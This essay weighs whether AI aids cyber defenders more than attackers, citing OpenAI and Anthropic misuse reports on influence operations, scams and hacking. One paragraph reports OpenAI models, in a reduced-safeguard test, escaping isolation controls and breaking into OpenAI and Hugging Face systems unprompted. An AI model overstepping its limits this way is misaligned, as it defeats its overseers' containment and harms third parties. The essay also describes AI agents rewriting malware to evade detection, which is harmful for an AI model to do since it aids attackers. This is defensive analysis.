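There is much less evidence about attribution and other work that involves piecing together public information. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found only one that measured how often a complete system hallucinated. The rate was 4% under favorable conditions. None of the studies of agents tested whether human oversight worked. Many of OpenAI's published cases involve Chinese, Russian or Persian, but none of the 74 studies evaluated language models on non-English material at scale.

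## Does AI help defenders more than attackers?

The asymmetry argument does not rest only on fast investigations. OpenAI has made four claims that together could support it:

1. Attackers become more efficient with AI but gain no new abilities.
2. Attackers who use a hosted model, meaning one that runs on its developer's servers, expose themselves to the developer's investigators.
3. Defenders gain speed and scale.
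4. The public gains too, for instance by asking ChatGPT whether a message is a scam.

OpenAI has asserted a version of each premise, though it limited the first to the cases it had investigated. Combining them into one argument, with the conclusion that AI helps defenders more, is a reconstruction. The conclusion does not follow from the four premises, because none of them compares how much AI helps defenders with how much it helps attackers.

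### Do attackers gain only efficiency?

In October 2025, OpenAI described three groups that had used ChatGPT to help develop malware or write phishing emails. It found no evidence that its models had given them new offensive capabilities. One group, which wrote in Chinese and targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry, mostly sought "incremental efficiency" in work it already did. Its operators discussed details of how to encrypt their malware's traffic, but used a simple fixed key to protect it.

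However, the models were improving quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise, a test of hacking skill, in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach the second-highest level on its scale of cybersecurity risk. Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that any defended environment would "pretty easily" catch attacks that relied on a model working for a long time.

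An incident less than a year later undercut that reassurance. During an internal test with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), sources told Bloomberg that the attack took hours and would have taken a human hacker weeks. This was not misuse, because nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, but it shows what a threat actor with similar models might be able to do.

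OpenAI's public statements became more urgent. In August 2026, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told the Guardian to expect "ongoing" and "persistent" AI cyberattacks, Tech.co's *OpenAI Leader* reports. OpenAI's open letter that month, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, predicted that such attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" within months.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence about real attackers. One French-speaking hacktivist used Claude against 42 organizations, mostly connected to European politics, and broke into at least 14 of them. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates ran agents around the clock to search network equipment for flaws, and found more than a dozen possible new ones in a month.

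Anthropic wrote that none of these operations depended on an entirely novel technique. This is consistent with OpenAI's premise, but "novel" is ambiguous. The hacktivist broke into at least four websites through a WordPress flaw that nobody had documented. Exploiting software flaws is an old technique, but this flaw was new, so defenders could not have had a patch ready.

Even if AI gives attackers no new abilities, making attacks cheaper can also change who gets attacked. Suppose an attack costs $10,000 in skilled labor and works one time in ten. It pays only against targets worth more than $100,000. If AI cuts the cost to $500, any target worth more than $5,000 becomes profitable. Anthropic likewise says that cheaper attacks make "previously marginal targets viable".

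Some evidence suggests that misuse is also becoming more serious. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise, and the score measures how worrying an account's activity was, not whether an attack succeeded. The strongest marker of a high-risk actor was using Claude to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, which only 54 of the accounts did.

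### Does using a hosted model expose attackers?

At OpenAI's June 2026 event, Nimmo said that some influence operations had adopted AI to stop making obvious language errors, but had not considered that this would let another team of investigators see them.

OpenAI's best example is A2Z, a network it banned in June 2024. OpenAI wrote in *Operation “A2Z”* (2024) that an operation on this scale would probably once have needed a large team of trolls. But because A2Z relied on AI for so many steps, from inventing biographies to proofreading replies, the ban interrupted all of them at once. Its roughly 150 known accounts stopped posting for about ten weeks, including the election periods in the EU, the UK and France.

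Some of the accounts then resumed without OpenAI's models. In April 2025, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* described an influence-for-hire business using Claude to run more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook. Anthropic banned the business, and OpenAI later linked it to the actor behind A2Z. In October 2025, Nimmo described the case without naming the operation and said that OpenAI could not see where the operators had gone next.

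Two companies caught the same actor, which supports the premise. But the actor had rebuilt a network of roughly the original size and was relying on AI for more of the work. It used Claude to decide whether each fake account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post.

A ban mainly interrupts an operation. If investigators catch an operation once a year and each ban stops it for ten weeks, it still runs for the other 42. But a political operation probably loses more if those ten weeks include three elections.

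An attacker's use of AI can also expose parts of an operation beyond its AI accounts. The August 2026 case of the sham think tank began with AI-generated social media posts, which OpenAI says led it to the much broader operation behind them.

One objection is that attackers can use a different model. "Stop News", a Russian operation that OpenAI had exposed in 2024, returned to ChatGPT for scripts and prompts for propaganda videos. OpenAI (2025) found that the operators were trying to make the videos with other companies' tools.

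The "cyber special operations" case is a clearer example. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. She had criticized China's human rights record in Inner Mongolia. The plan included negative comments from fake accounts, complaints to Japanese politicians from people posing as foreign residents, and attempts to stir up anger about American tariffs. ChatGPT refused to help.

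About two weeks later, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report that was clearly about the same campaign. The report included a hashtag, which OpenAI then found on X, the Japanese art site Pixiv and the blogging platform Blogspot, in posts going back to late October. The posts did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. In other reports, the user mentioned teams experimenting with DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese open-weight models, on their own machines, though OpenAI could not confirm this.

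The refusal apparently did not stop the campaign, but OpenAI learned of a program involving hundreds of staff because one person wanted help editing reports. This supports the premise, though the discovery depended on the user's mistake. If the user had edited the reports with a model on the teams' own machines, OpenAI would probably have learned nothing.

Such mistakes may become less common as open-weight models improve. In *The Defender's Window* (August 2026), OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that recent open-weight models were only a few months behind the best models at hacking. Many attackers may not need models that capable. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said that "even capable mid-tier systems" can give attackers a meaningful advantage, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026).

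Attackers can also keep using a hosted model under someone else's name. The French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a model. The campaign's requests were mixed in with those of the Anthropic customers who owned the keys. Anthropic still caught the campaign, but stolen keys make it harder to work out who is responsible, and a company cannot simply ban the customer whose key was stolen.

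### Do defenders gain more speed and scale?

Even if OpenAI's investigators now do in minutes what used to take days, AI helps defenders more only if attackers gain less from the same tools. One case suggests that attackers may gain about as much. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic found a single religious affairs intelligence office in China had replaced "many teams of analysts" and now uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. OpenAI says its own team uses AI in much the same way, but the Chinese office does so for state surveillance.

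In hacking, attackers can automate their response to defenders. Security companies traditionally find a piece of malware and write a signature that recognizes it, which forces the attacker to build something new. One Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products had detected its malware, then rewrite and rebuild it until they no longer did. Anthropic concluded that AI "has inverted the cost back onto defenders", since the attacker can now evade each new signature with very little effort. It added that attackers can outpace defenders this way "at least in theory", and it did not report how quickly the new versions were detected.

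One advantage AI companies have over social media platforms is that they may see an influence operation while its operators are still planning it. Anthropic said this often let it act before an operation got started. But Anthropic, like OpenAI, loses sight of an operation once the content leaves its platform.

Defenders also know only about the operations they catch. By June 2026, OpenAI had identified 61 misuse operations in a little over two years, but such a count can rise even as defenders catch a smaller share of all operations. If investigators used to catch 20 operations out of 100 and now catch 40 out of 300, their count has doubled, but the share they catch has fallen from 20% to 13%.

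### Does the public gain too?

OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to check for scams up to three times as often as scammers use it, and cites this as evidence of a public benefit. Nimmo said that people ask it about suspicious messages millions of times a month. The company also wrote that, in every scam operation it had disrupted since its previous report, it had seen ChatGPT correctly identify the scam for users who asked.

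This is good evidence that people find the tool useful, but a ratio of uses does not measure harm prevented. Someone can use one request to check a suspicious text message, while a scammer can use one to write a message and send it to thousands of people. Many people who check a message would have ignored it anyway, and many scammers would have run their scams without AI.

Suppose people use ChatGPT to check for scams 300 times for every 100 times scammers use it, and each successful scam costs the victim $1,000. If 1% of the checks prevent a loss and 5% of the scammers' uses cause a loss that would not have happened otherwise, ChatGPT saves people $3,000 and costs them $5,000, so it does more harm than good. If the percentages are reversed, it saves them $15,000 and costs them $1,000, even though the ratio of checks to scammers' uses is still three to one.

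Who does the checking also matters. At the October 2025 event, Sciutto pointed out that the people most at risk, such as grandparents, might not know they could use ChatGPT this way. Nimmo agreed and said OpenAI was working with civil society groups to reach them. He also said the company was not looking at who made the requests.

The losses on the other side are hard to measure too. The dating scam aimed at Indonesian men appeared to involve hundreds of targets at a time and bring in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI had only the scammers' own records and could not verify them. One letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah from a victim. (OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but it is closer to $1,200.)

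Some scammers exploit people's efforts to protect themselves. Another ring, also very likely in Cambodia, used ChatGPT to pose as law firms that could recover money lost to earlier scams. It directed some victims to a copy of the FBI's website for reporting internet crime. These victims already knew they had been scammed, and the ring targeted them because they were looking for help.

### How the answer differs between kinds of misuse

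The argument is strongest for influence operations, where writing was rarely the hardest part. An operation also needs an audience, which AI does not automatically supply. Zhang said some tweets from the data center campaign had about three views, two of which he suspected were his and Nimmo's. A French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on roughly 70 fake news sites. Most of the articles Anthropic identified got little visible response.

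The exceptions mostly had another way to reach people. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic broadcast its material on an FM radio station funded by the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization. Another operation, which Nimmo described, placed articles in major African newspapers under the name of a fictitious Norwegian academic. AI probably made both operations cheaper to run, but they reached people through the radio station and the newspapers.

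Small audiences are less reassuring when the aim is harassment, which can succeed even if only the target sees it. The "cyber special operations" user described provoking a Chinese dissident, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filing thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI could not confirm that this had happened, but X had restricted Hui's account by November 2025.

Scams fall in between. A scammer also has to reach people, and OpenAI thinks a scam's success depends significantly on the method used, such as targeted advertising. But a scam can make money from just a few victims, and much of the work is conversation and translation, which AI does well.

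The argument is most doubtful for hacking, because models can now carry out much of an attack themselves. Andrew Rubin, who runs the security company Illumio, told Axios that "our defenses are not prepared to keep up." The essay *Be skeptical of OpenAI’s rogue hacker agent story* disagrees, suggesting that such warnings may serve OpenAI's interests and that there is no reason for systems to become less secure if both sides have equally powerful AI.

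However, equal access can favor either side, as a simple model shows. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws. Defenders search it first and find some share of them. Attackers then search with an equally good tool, which has the same chance of finding each remaining flaw.

| Share of flaws the AI finds | Flaws left for attackers to find, if defenders fix all they found | If defenders fix half of what they found |
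|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 95 |
| 30% | 210 | 255 |
| 50% | 250 | 375 |
| 80% | 160 | 480 |
| 95% | 48 | 499 |

If defenders fix everything they find, better AI helps attackers until it can find half of the flaws, and then increasingly helps defenders. If they fix only half of what they find, attackers gain from every improvement. The model understates defenders' prospects in one respect, since two copies of the same tool would tend to find the same flaws, which helps whoever searches first. But it also doesn't account for the fact that an attacker may need only one flaw.

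Some defenders can easily fix flaws with AI. Brockman had ChatGPT examine his personal website, and it found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them within roughly an hour. He argues that AI may shift the economics of security "in ways that fundamentally advantage defenders", partly because models could write safer code and prove mathematically that it is secure. Fixing flaws is much harder for hospitals and water utilities, which often lack security staff. OpenAI also acknowledges in its open letter that some systems cannot be patched without disrupting essential services.

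Giving defenders a head start is therefore central to OpenAI's strategy. In 2026, the company began releasing its models' hacking abilities only to defenders it trusted, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had comparable tools. It calls this period the "defender's window". In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described the advantage as "meaningful but potentially temporary".
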